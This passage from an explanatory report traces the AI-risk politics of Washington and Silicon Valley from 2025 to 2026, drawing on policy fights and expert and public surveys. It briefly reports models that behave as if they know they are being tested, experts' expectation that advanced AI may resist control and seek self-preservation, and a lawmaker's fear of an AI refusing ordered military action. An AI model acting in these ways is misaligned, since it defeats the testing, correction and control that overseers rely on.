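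Clark's main evidence was that newer models sometimes behave as if they know someone is testing them. He said his argument did not require AI to be conscious. He saw the behavior as a symptom of something complicated inside the system that its makers could not fully explain or predict, and that alone frightened him. He also noted that AI was beginning to help build its successors. He wanted companies to share more of what they knew and to listen to the public's worries about jobs and children as well as his own.

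Sacks replied on X the next day, October 14, accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture usually means that an industry gains control of the agency meant to supervise it. Sacks meant that Anthropic was frightening the government into writing rules that Anthropic could easily follow but smaller competitors could not. He added that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports that he also accused the company of trying to impose "woke AI" on the country.

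Clark called the attack perplexing and told Bloomberg that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. eWeek's *Anthropic Feud With the White House Exposes Deep Divide on AI Oversight* (2025) summarizes the interview, in which he said the company would have preferred a federal law but had supported California's because Washington had not acted. He asked whether Sacks, who also said he wanted federal rules, had published any. Other grievances also contributed to the quarrel. Amodei had supported Kamala Harris for president, and Anthropic refused to let contractors for agencies such as the FBI use its models for domestic surveillance. Some White House officials considered that refusal a moral judgment on police work.

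Amodei answered on October 21 in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He said he strongly agreed with Vance's recent remarks that the country should get the most from AI's helpful uses while limiting the harmful ones. He listed Anthropic's work for the government and denied that its models were politically biased. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) quotes his view that managing AI's effects should be "a matter of policy over politics." On start-ups, he pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that Anthropic had asked for such an exemption.

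The exemption weakens Sacks's theory, because a company trying to crush small rivals would not ask California to exempt them. Sacks could still reply that successful start-ups would outgrow it, and that California's law would encourage harsher ones elsewhere. His claim about the state frenzy is harder to defend, because state legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025 and few concerned the dangers that worry Anthropic.

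Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged from long experience of corporate talk that Anthropic's Clark and Amodei meant what they said. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) raised the possibility of hypocrisy on both sides, since Anthropic was spending billions to build what it feared, and Sacks, an investor in government, was warning of capture by industry. Sacks had also signed a plan in July acknowledging that developers often cannot explain what their models do. Clark started from nearly the same point and concluded that people should be afraid and companies should disclose more, while the White House concluded that the government should fund research and move faster.

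The exchange divided Silicon Valley more than it divided the coasts. Reid Hoffman, who had worked with Sacks at PayPal and helped fund OpenAI early on, took Anthropic's side (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI had already launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised more than $100 million to elect candidates friendly to the industry. Sacks was still accusing Amodei of regulatory capture in August 2026 (Fortune, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*).

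### The December order

Supporters of preemption tried Congress once more in the autumn, by way of the annual defense bill. Republicans were divided, and their leaders dropped the provision in December. Trump then acted alone. The executive order he signed on December 11 could not cancel any state law, because a president has no such power. As the Center for AI Safety explains, he told federal agencies to make such laws costly to keep:

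- The attorney general would form a task force to challenge them in court, for example as violations of free speech.
- The commerce secretary would identify states with offending laws and declare them ineligible for federal broadband money. Other agencies would look for grants they could use the same way.
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national rule on what developers must disclose about their models.
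- The Federal Trade Commission would explain when a state law that makes AI alter truthful answers conflicts with federal rules against deception.
- Sacks and Kratsios would draft a law for Congress that overrides state rules but leaves some alone, including those on child safety.

The exception for child safety addressed one of the objections that had defeated the moratorium. Smith reports that Trump and Sacks quietly scaled the order back before Trump signed it, and describes growing opposition from both ends of the political spectrum. Bannon, the commentator Tucker Carlson and progressive Democrats were telling voters that rich Californians had released a product that would take their jobs and stunt their children's minds. Their supporters distrusted Silicon Valley as a whole and had little reason to care whether Sacks or Clark was right about AI.

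New York was the first test of whether Trump's December order directing federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws would deter states from enacting them. Its legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June, requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents or face heavy fines. One of Leading the Future's first advertisements attacked Alex Bores, the Democratic assemblyman who sponsored the bill. Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, had wanted a weaker version. She signed it later in December, after legislators agreed to cut the fines and bring the text close to California's, though New York developers would have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days.

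## What surveys and public records show about each group's beliefs

Sacks, Clark and the other people who argued about AI in public between 2023 and 2025 were prominent, and most had something to gain or lose by what they said, so their statements are weak evidence of what a typical engineer in San Francisco or a typical Senate aide believes. A survey could provide better evidence, but nobody seems to have asked employees of Bay Area AI companies and people who work on national policy in Washington the same questions about AI's dangers.

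Researchers have instead surveyed people who resemble one side or the other, such as machine learning researchers, county officials, state legislators and California residents. Response rates are often 10% or lower, and people who answer a survey about AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do. But these surveys cover far more people than Rinehart's dozen meetings or Harbath's week of conversations, and several of the results do not fit a split between the coasts.

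### Which harms matter

Most local elected officials expect AI to harm privacy and public debate, and many expect it to reduce jobs. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 county, city and township officials in the spring of 2022 and 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. The questions covered AI's effects between 2025 and 2050. Across both surveys, 83% expected more surveillance, 69% more misinformation, 64% less secure data and 59% more political polarization, while 53% expected a threat to American democracy. In their own communities, 48% expected fewer jobs and 17% expected more. About a fifth did not know how AI would affect bias and discrimination, which Washington's civil rights camp had made its main complaint. None of the officials held state or federal office, so their views are only a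 rough guide to Washington's.

State governments have put similar worries in writing. By 2025, 31 states had set up committees to study AI, and 18 had published reports. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compared the risks in those reports with the AI Risk Repository, a catalog of more than 700 risks drawn from 65 research documents. It counted a risk if a report mentioned it even briefly.

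| Risk | Research documents that mention it | State reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency | 33% | 5% |
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 40% | 44% |
| More inequality and worse jobs | 41% | 44% |
| Systems that work less well for some groups | 17% | 50% |
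| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |

The fear that gave rise to the Bay Area's AI safety community does not appear in a single state report. Three of the 18 mention cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. (The text of the paper puts that share at 13%, but no whole number of reports out of 18 comes to 13%, so the table is more likely to be right.)

These numbers don't measure the coastal divide, because one of the 18 reports came from California, where officials wrote as little about runaway AI as officials in Oklahoma did. The California report dates from 2023 and covered generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. A year later, staff of the California Assembly cited human extinction in their analysis of Wiener's bill, so the omission in 2023 may reflect the committee's assignment more than anyone's beliefs. Migineishvili and colleagues also acknowledge that the comparison is lopsided.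 The research documents are in the repository because they classify AI's risks, while many of the committees were asked to find ways for their state to profit from AI.

State bills show a similar pattern. The most common theme among the roughly 1,000 AI bills before state legislatures in 2025 was the government's own use of AI (223 bills), followed by consumer protection, according to a preliminary count in the University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025*. New York legislators introduced 30 of the 223 bills, and California legislators introduced 14.

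Members of Congress have raised equally practical concerns. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Min, describes a House subcommittee roundtable in April 2026. The discussion reportedly turned toward existential questions, but James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, was alarmed that federal workers might be giving sensitive government data to chatbots, and William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether to outlaw AI pornography that uses a real person's likeness. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that an AI system might stop American forces from using lethal force because it judged the action immoral. Google employees who protested Project Maven had feared nearly the opposite.

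For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) emailed all 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. Of those who responded, 73% chose a statement calling AI's social and ethical risks "a major concern" over one saying such risks would not be too hard to address. Democrats (76%) and Republicans (70%) chose it at similar rates.

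That agreement ended when the risks became specific. In 2019 Idaho's legislature considered a bill on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. The bill passed unanimously after its sponsor dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias but kept a requirement to let the public inspect it. In 2021 Colorado's legislators split along party lines over discrimination by insurers' algorithms. These cases suggest that racial bias divides politicians by party wherever they live.

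*The Bay Area Stands Alone on AI* (Klaus and Baldassare, 2025) reports on a survey of California residents that Carnegie California, the West Coast office of a Washington think tank, ran in the summer of 2025. Bay Area residents were more worried than other Californians about bias and discrimination, harmful content, false answers from AI and a decline in the quality of work. Worry about privacy, deepfakes, fraud and misinformation varied less across the state. Bay Area residents were also less likely to think AI would reduce the number of jobs, and most wanted the government to use AI to become more efficient.

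This finding fits neither Harbath's description of a region that sees AI only as a tool nor Rinehart's of one preoccupied with extinction. However, most people in the Bay Area do not work for an AI company, so this is not a survey of Silicon Valley. Klaus and Baldassare also describe most of the regional differences without giving percentages, so readers cannot tell from their article whether the gaps are large.

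### How soon AI will match people

One survey comes close to comparing the two groups' timelines directly. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, pays a panel of experts to make regular forecasts about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first three rounds, held in the second half of 2025. Of the 339 experts, 76 worked in the AI industry and 119 on policy. Twenty of the industry group worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or NVIDIA. Members of the policy group came from organizations such as RAND, CSET, the AI Now Institute, Data & Society and the Foundation for American Innovation, which together cover most of the positions in Washington's debate.

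All respondents forecast the same things, such as the share of American working hours that AI would assist in 2030 (the median expert predicted 18%) and the share of ride-hailing trips that driverless cars would provide (20%). Murphy and colleagues then compared the forecasts of experts from industry, policy, computer science and economics, two groups at a time. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20 at the threshold they used, and because the same people answered every question, a modest excess is weak evidence that the groups differ. They concluded that the four groups expect much the same future.

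The result is weaker than it looks. Four groups make six pairs, so only 68 of the 408 comparisons were between industry and policy, and the total of 32 does not show how many of those differed. With about a hundred people in each group, a moderate gap could also go undetected. People with ties to effective altruism made up 28% of respondents but 14% of those the institute had invited. The overall results hardly changed when Murphy and colleagues gave these people less weight, but they did not apply that correction to the comparisons between groups. Open Philanthropy helped fund the research. Think tank researchers' views may also differ from those of senators. The questions were about how fast AI would advance and spread, so two people could agree on every answer and still disagree about whether to be afraid.

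The panel differed much more from the heads of the leading laboratories, who were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Most of the experts thought that was too early, and those who worked in industry gave similar answers to the rest. Anyone who takes Altman and Amodei as typical of Silicon Valley may therefore think people there expect AGI sooner than they do. But employees of the top laboratories made up 18% of the people invited and only 8% of those who answered, so the panel underrepresents the people most likely to agree with the laboratory heads.

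The institute asked its panel to consider three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress, and to predict what share of the panel would choose each one in 2030 as the closest match to reality. The average prediction was 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The institute first reported this result, one of the panel's best known, as the probability experts gave each scenario. It reworded its report after Bouchard (2025) objected to the question's framing in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*.

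*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's answers to a more direct question, asked in April and May 2026. The question defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals on nearly all the useful tasks in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If it did arrive by then, the median date was 2050. Together, those answers imply a roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2050, a very different outlook from expecting it before 2030.

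Experts have tended to expect AI advances later than they came. Murphy and colleagues note that in 2022 both specialists and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, badly underestimated how far AI would get by 2025. In a smaller example from the 2026 round, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the round closed, METR, which runs such tests, had already measured a model at 3.1 hours.

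Larger surveys of AI researchers show the expected date of AGI moving closer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares a survey published in 2018 (median date 2061) with one from 2023 (median date 2047). Researchers may have changed their minds because they saw progress. The shift may also partly reflect an old habit among forecasters of placing AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever the year. The 2023 answer was 24 years away, and so was the panel's in 2026. Habit cannot explain the whole shift, because 2061 was more than 40 years away when researchers chose it.

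Few members of Congress discuss AGI timelines in public. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a LessWrong post apparently from around the start of 2026, used one language model to search for every member's statements on AI and another to score them from 0 to 100. It found no substantial quotes from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, and identified roughly 20 who took AGI seriously.

The writer lists 21 names, made up of ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders, an independent. Only two, Ted Lieu and Brad Sherman, represent California. By the writer's descriptions, seven of the 21 cared mainly or only about losing a race with China, and six of those seven were Republicans. Among all the members who had said anything, most brought up China when they talked about AI.

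The writer checked many of the quotations and found few errors, but still warns that the scores are noisy. Treating the count as a measure of belief raises bigger problems. A member who has never mentioned AGI may think it impossible, or may sit on a committee that rarely deals with it, such as agriculture. Members who do mention it may not feel strongly about it. One reader who works in politics commented that a lawmaker can profess concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it. A single label also doesn't record changes of mind. Lieu is listed as taking both AGI and existential risk seriously, without the doubts he voiced in 2024.

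### How likely a catastrophe is

AI experts disagree with one another about catastrophic risk more than a simple East Coast–West Coast divide would suggest. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people with training or experience in machine learning, of whom 111 replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and most of the rest were industry engineers and AI safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Their answers to four of the statements show this disagreement.

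| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The answers fell into two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe was exaggerated. They also wanted AGI sooner. People in the second saw future AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Clark argued for the second view when he described AI as a creature, and the builders Harbath met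 sound like the first cluster.

On most of these statements, engineers and academics gave similar answers, and safety researchers answered differently from both. Rinehart and Harbath could easily have met people from different clusters in the same city. But Field's sample is too small and scattered to prove this. Judging by his percentages, it included at most about 18 people from industry and ten safety researchers, and most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship in Cambridge, England.

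The clusters also overlapped. While 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Someone could reasonably hold both views if they think the danger is real but the publicity is excessive.

Field found that the least concerned respondents knew the least about AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard the name of *instrumental convergence*, the basic idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Field concluded that better explanations would help. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary, and a one-time survey cannot show whether the knowledge or the concern came first.

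A much larger survey by the research group AI Impacts, which Field cites, reached thousands of researchers. About 40% of them put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%, so concern extends far beyond the people who have built careers on AI risk.

In May and June 2026, the forecasting panel answered questions about specific disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. Experts estimated the chance that AI would cause one, first assuming slow progress up to 2030 and then assuming rapid progress.

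| Catastrophe caused by AI | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

On these figures, someone who expects rapid progress should rate the danger this century five times as high as someone who expects slow progress. Much of the apparent disagreement about danger may therefore be about timelines. Krishnan thought imminent AGI had been proven wrong, while Amodei thought serious misuse might be one to three years away, yet both could in principle accept these figures. The institute's summary does not separate industry from policy respondents, so it cannot show whether the two groups would accept them.

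Experts thought smaller disasters were far more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public gave 35%.

Here the public looks less worried than the experts, but an earlier study found the reverse. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which 120 machine learning researchers and 400 registered voters rated the likelihood and impact of 18 dangers, from biased decisions to the collapse of civilization. The voters rated the dangers as more likely and more damaging than the researchers did. Both groups thought the existential dangers were less likely than the economic and ethical ones, but much more damaging if they happened.

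The studies were done two years apart with different experts, and news in between may have changed people's views. The type of question probably matters too, because someone can be very worried about AI in general and still hesitate to predict a specific number of deaths by a specific date. Someone who wants to show that either group is more afraid can therefore do so by choosing the question.

The meaning of "catastrophe" also varies. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026), 272 international experts judged each of 24 risks, including false information, more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. They cannot all have been thinking of the death of a tenth of humanity. Giansiracusa's complaint about p(doom) applies to professional surveys too.

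Almost no comparable evidence exists for Washington. The LessWrong review scored members of Congress on their concern about a threat to all of humanity, separately from the contest with China. Most of the highest scorers were Democrats, though the writer admits the chart looks mostly like noise. Three of the most concerned had technical training. Bill Foster of Illinois is a physicist who programmed neural networks in the 1990s, Lieu studied computer science at Stanford, and Don Beyer of Virginia was studying for a master's degree in machine learning at 75. The writer inferred that people who know the technology fear it. Three politicians are too few to support that conclusion, and Jay Obernolte, who already has a master's degree in AI, is not on the list.

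Local officials far from both Washington and San Francisco became more pessimistic about AI after ChatGPT's release, according to Hatz and colleagues. In 2022, 37% expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be positive and 35% expected it to be negative. A year later, 22% expected a positive effect and 55% a negative one. Expecting a negative effect does not necessarily mean expecting a catastrophe.

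### What government should do

Most of these samples show support for some kind of regulation. Among local officials, it rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. Support rose most among Republicans, from 43% to 68%, compared with 75% to 84% among Democrats. Hatz and colleagues found that the two parties expected similar effects from AI but differed more about what to do. Majorities favored stricter privacy rules (80%), rules to ensure that AI in use is safe, robust and fair (72%), and audits for bias in hiring software (52%). Yet 52% of the officials said they lacked the information to make decisions about AI in their own jobs.

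In the survey of state legislators by Jacobson and colleagues, 65% wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties disagreed about how to regulate it, with 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans favoring formal government regulation. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight, and they also ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did among the groups worth listening to on AI.

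Those answers came almost a year before ChatGPT's release, and some legislators are still undecided. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports on an anonymous poll that March, answered by 40 Ohio legislators. Most of them used AI in their work, and they were unsure how to regulate it and which level of government should do so.

Only one of these surveys covered congressional staff. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) relays a finding that 57% of House and Senate aides wanted a "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules instead of a single set of federal rules. The White House was then trying to override state laws, so the result suggests that many of the people who draft bills did not share that aim. But the institute gives no sample size, and describing the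 combination as "reasonable" in the question probably encouraged aides to choose it.

Foreign policy specialists worry more about whether any government can act than about which one does. For the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, Brandt and Segal asked specialists how AI would affect the world order by 2035. Almost all agreed that governments were failing to keep pace and that AI laboratories were already gaining power at governments' expense. In September 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* described another group of specialists, including former under secretaries, retired generals and former White House security officials. Because 93% of them had worked on AI policy, they resemble the specialists who advise Washington more than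 they resemble the average official.

Technical experts also see a role for government. Noetel's panel gave the most responsibility for dealing with AI's risks to developers and governing bodies, including regulators. In the study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, more than half of both researchers and voters wanted international institutions to manage the risks. Researchers were less willing than voters to leave the job to technology companies (about 15% compared with about 26%), although only 120 of the 8,000 researchers invited replied. Voters were much keener than researchers to slow AI down.

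In the spring of 2026, the median expert on the forecasting panel gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The experts were estimating how likely a restriction was, not whether they wanted one. Some of those who expected a later date thought companies would voluntarily hold back dangerous models.

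Two surveys of Californians from mid-2025 seem to disagree about industry's role in regulating AI. Klaus and Baldassare found overwhelming support for having the organizations that use AI help write guidelines for it. *Mapping California's AI Tribes, From Optimists to Alarmed Populists* (Stone, 2025) found deep distrust of industry-led solutions and 70% support for strong, enforceable laws. Its respondents trusted California's government far more than the federal government to produce such laws. The two findings are compatible, since a person can want companies to help write rules without trusting them to enforce those rules on themselves. The sponsors may also matter, because TechEquity, one of the groups behind the second survey, campaigns for stricter treatment of technology companies.

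Stone and his partners sorted Californians into five groups by their values and fears:

- *Market Optimists* (14%) were mostly men in mid-career, often in technology or biotech, who thought government would get in the way.
- *Hopeful Regulators* (23%) were just as enthusiastic about AI and wanted enforceable rules for it.
- *Pragmatic Skeptics* (14%), who were younger and more often women, worried about jobs, inequality and privacy.
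- *Alarmed Populists* (19%), an older group, saw AI as a mysterious force that unaccountable elites had let loose.
- *Cautiously Disengaged* people (30%) distrusted AI's decisions but saw little connection between the subject and their own lives.

Most members of Congress bring up the race with China when they talk about AI. The subject appealed to Alarmed Populists, who already feared powerful outsiders. But hearing about China made Market Optimists, the group closest to the industry's outlook, less enthusiastic. Pragmatic Skeptics, the group most critical of the industry, suspected that companies were using the race to distract people from inequality at home.

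Stone argues that such worldviews explain opinions about AI better than party, age or income does. This is partly a result of his method, because groups formed from people's attitudes are bound to predict attitudes well. His first two groups are still informative, because Market Optimists and Hopeful Regulators had similar demographics and were equally excited about AI, yet wanted opposite things from government. The Hopeful Regulators, who wanted rules, were the larger group. Stone does not say how many people in either group lived in the Bay Area.

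## January to August 2026: Voters' grievances and AI security incidents

Opinion in Washington about AI risk changed considerably in the first eight months of 2026. The first cause was voters' complaints, which were more about electricity bills and children than about AI escaping human control. From April, officials also had evidence that AI models could break into computer systems better than almost any person could.

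### A San Franciscan in Washington

In February, San Francisco writer Jasmine Sun spent five days in Washington meeting people in AI policy and the media. She especially wanted to meet "AI populists," whose views were furthest from those of her own technocratic circle. In her report for jasmi.news, she called Washington arguably the city that takes AGI most seriously after San Francisco, but she found that people in the two cities had opposite instincts about it. AI researchers imagined "growing a loving machine God," she wrote, while policymakers rushed to contain it, and every conversation in Washington started with damage control.

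Sun's description seems to conflict with Mark Beall's complaint the year before that concern about AGI had hardly reached Washington, perhaps because she mostly met people who work on AI or write about it. They can believe in AGI while most of Congress never mentions it.

Even these people talked most about data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. Critics accused them of draining water, raising electricity prices and creating too few jobs. Opponents had put more than 60 bills before Virginia's legislature, and legislators in six states had proposed moratoriums on construction. Sun did not feel strongly about data centers until she spent a morning in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has roughly one for every two square miles. They loomed over backyards and schools, hissing and rattling, and stood on three sides of a 300-year-old cemetery. She came to understand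 the distaste, though she still thought people had dramatically overstated the effect on water. Andy Masley, who leads Washington's effective altruists, gave the best rebuttal of the water claims. He worries about AI's dangers, but he was unwilling to leave a false claim uncorrected just because it hurt the industry.

Voters' other major worry was harm to children. Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer, teenagers who killed themselves with what Sun describes as encouragement from their chatbots, were widely known. Social conservatives worried that machines were replacing human relationships, while progressives objected to companies they thought did not care whom they hurt. In October 2025 Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the senators behind the 2023 licensing plan, had introduced the GUARD Act to keep minors away from "companion" chatbots. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously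 on April 30, 2026, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). Sun thought people were acting on their regrets about social media. Sun also thought San Francisco might be particularly blind to this concern, because the internet had improved the lives of most people in the industry, which made it hard for them to see how differently an average user might experience the same products.

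New models were arriving within days of each other, and Sun's friends at the AI laboratories told her there was no time to deal with policy. They sympathized with people whom AI might hurt, but most had no good answers about jobs, education or relationships. Each side also knew little about how the other lived. Hawley had proposed rules for ChatGPT for years before he first tried it in December, and Sun found it almost as bad that Sam Altman could not imagine raising his child without AI.

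She said that all the money was on one side and all the people on the other. The people did not trust one another, though. Some who feared human extinction had begun regularly visiting Republican Senate offices, and Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute and wants to pause AI, held a public discussion with Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida. One conservative wondered whether such people really cared about children, or were pretending to because talk of extinction had failed. Sun guessed that it was some of both, which would mean that the issues people campaigned on in Washington no longer reliably showed what they feared most.

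Like Harbath's, Sun's report is weak because it describes a week of conversations, and Sun had also sought out populists. Her account of lab researchers still usefully adds to Harbath's. The researchers ignored Washington because they thought AI was about to change everything, whereas the builders Harbath described seemed to think of it as one more tool.

### A federal framework and two gatherings in March

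In his December order, Trump had told his advisers to draft a law overriding state AI rules. The result was the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on March 20. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* explains that it was a nonbinding list of recommendations to Congress. David Sacks grouped the framework's aims into "5 Cs," which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026) lists as child safety, communities, creators, censorship and competitiveness.

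Trump's officials asked Congress for the following, among other things:

- AI services likely to attract minors would have to check users' ages, for example by asking a parent, and reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm.
- Households would not pay more for electricity because of new data centers.
- Congress would create no new agency to regulate AI.
- States could not regulate the development of AI, or punish a developer when someone else used its model to break the law.
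- States could still enforce general laws on fraud, children and consumer protection, decide where data centers go, and set rules for their own use of AI.

The officials had heard the voters' complaints, but they offered much less to people worried about catastrophic risk. Their only recommendation for that group was that national security agencies should have the expertise to understand frontier models and plan for any concerns. The ban on state rules for AI development would also have threatened the safety laws California and New York had just passed.

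The following Tuesday, more than 1,000 people attended the Hill and Valley Forum, the group of lawmakers and technology investors that had helped launch Trump's AI Action Plan. In *AI schism grips Washington as Tech, Labor vie for upper hand*, Birnbaum and Seddiq describe a day of praise for Trump and talk of staying ahead of China, with OpenAI and Google among the sponsors. Delian Asparouhov, an investor who co-founded the forum, said its purpose was to end "this Cold War between Silicon Valley and the Hill." That week Trump appointed Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Marc Andreessen to a new technology council. Sacks, who had just stepped down as AI czar, would lead it with Michael Kratsios.

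Two days later the AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions, held a conference on AI in Washington. Its president, Liz Shuler, complained that technology companies were "basically running our government" and that nobody else talked about workers. Tegmark, who also spoke there, asked people to raise their hands if they wanted AI that would make them economically obsolete, and told them that the country regulated sandwich shops more than AI.

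Both groups met in Washington and wanted a national standard for AI, but they disagreed about whether it should speed up or restrain the technology. By then, people with the optimistic view associated with Silicon Valley had their own Washington conferences, a presidential council and influence with the White House, so people in the capital could hardly have all shared one opinion about AI.

Axios' *AI optimism collides with public fear* reports similar exchanges at a summit in Washington that month. Dina Powell McCormick, the president of Meta, called AI an "equalizer." Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, responded that "empathetic" was not the first word that came to mind about the industry's leaders, and that voters with pitchforks would come for them from the left and the right. Yet he considered a national moratorium on data centers "idiocy." Hawley warned that voters would punish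 lawmakers who let the companies disregard their interests. Both senators were describing their constituents' fears, which they may or may not have shared.

### Why the executives' proposals stalled

In April OpenAI published a paper on industrial policy that compared AI to the Industrial Revolution and suggested tax reform and a four-day workweek. Anthropic wanted audits of AI's effect on jobs, more government testing of models and tighter export controls. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* predicted that Congress would not adopt such proposals, because it had a long record of failing to pass technology laws and now faced heavy lobbying and anxious constituents. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was already concentrating on the states, where he thought the chances of success were better in an election year.

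Nand Mulchandani, a former chief technology officer of the CIA, blamed a contest for power. "Both coasts think that they're in charge," he said, adding that Silicon Valley's power now rivaled a government's. Axios offered a more cynical explanation, that companies could propose sweeping policies knowing Congress would ignore them, and later say they had warned Washington. That explanation is difficult to test, but Anthropic had backed state laws that imposed duties on itself, which a company interested only in appearances would have had less reason to do.

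### A model too good at hacking

On April 7 Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) rates the model above "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in a system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model to roughly 50 organizations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, so they could fix their software before anyone else had a comparable tool.

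Within hours, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of the big banks to an urgent meeting that same Tuesday, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Ten days later Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Dario Amodei. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) notes that the meeting was awkward because the government was fighting Anthropic in court. The Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" after it insisted on limits to the military's use of its models. Some officials were removing Anthropic's models from government while others were trying to get Mythos into more agencies.

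In early May 2026, Trump administration officials were discussing government review of powerful AI models before release, an idea they had mocked under Biden. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* contrasts this with JD Vance's speech in Paris the previous year, when he dismissed "hand-wringing about safety." (The writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) Google, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models early. The department's testing office was Biden's AI Safety Institute, which Trump's officials had renamed, removing the word "safety." Kevin Hassett, director of Trump's National Economic Council, said companies should release future models only after they had been "proven safe — just like an FDA drug."

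Goldman (2026), in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, points out that the officials talked about immediate threats to national security and hardly at all about existential danger. They had not come to share the Bay Area's fear of extinction. Their focus on immediate threats probably explains why one model had an effect that three years of warnings had not. Several agencies already had the job of preventing cyberattacks, and engineers could confirm a flaw by looking at the code, but nobody could confirm the danger of superintelligence that way. It was also much harder now to dismiss the cyberattacks in Scott Wiener's vetoed bill as theoretical, as the trade group NetChoice had done in 2024.

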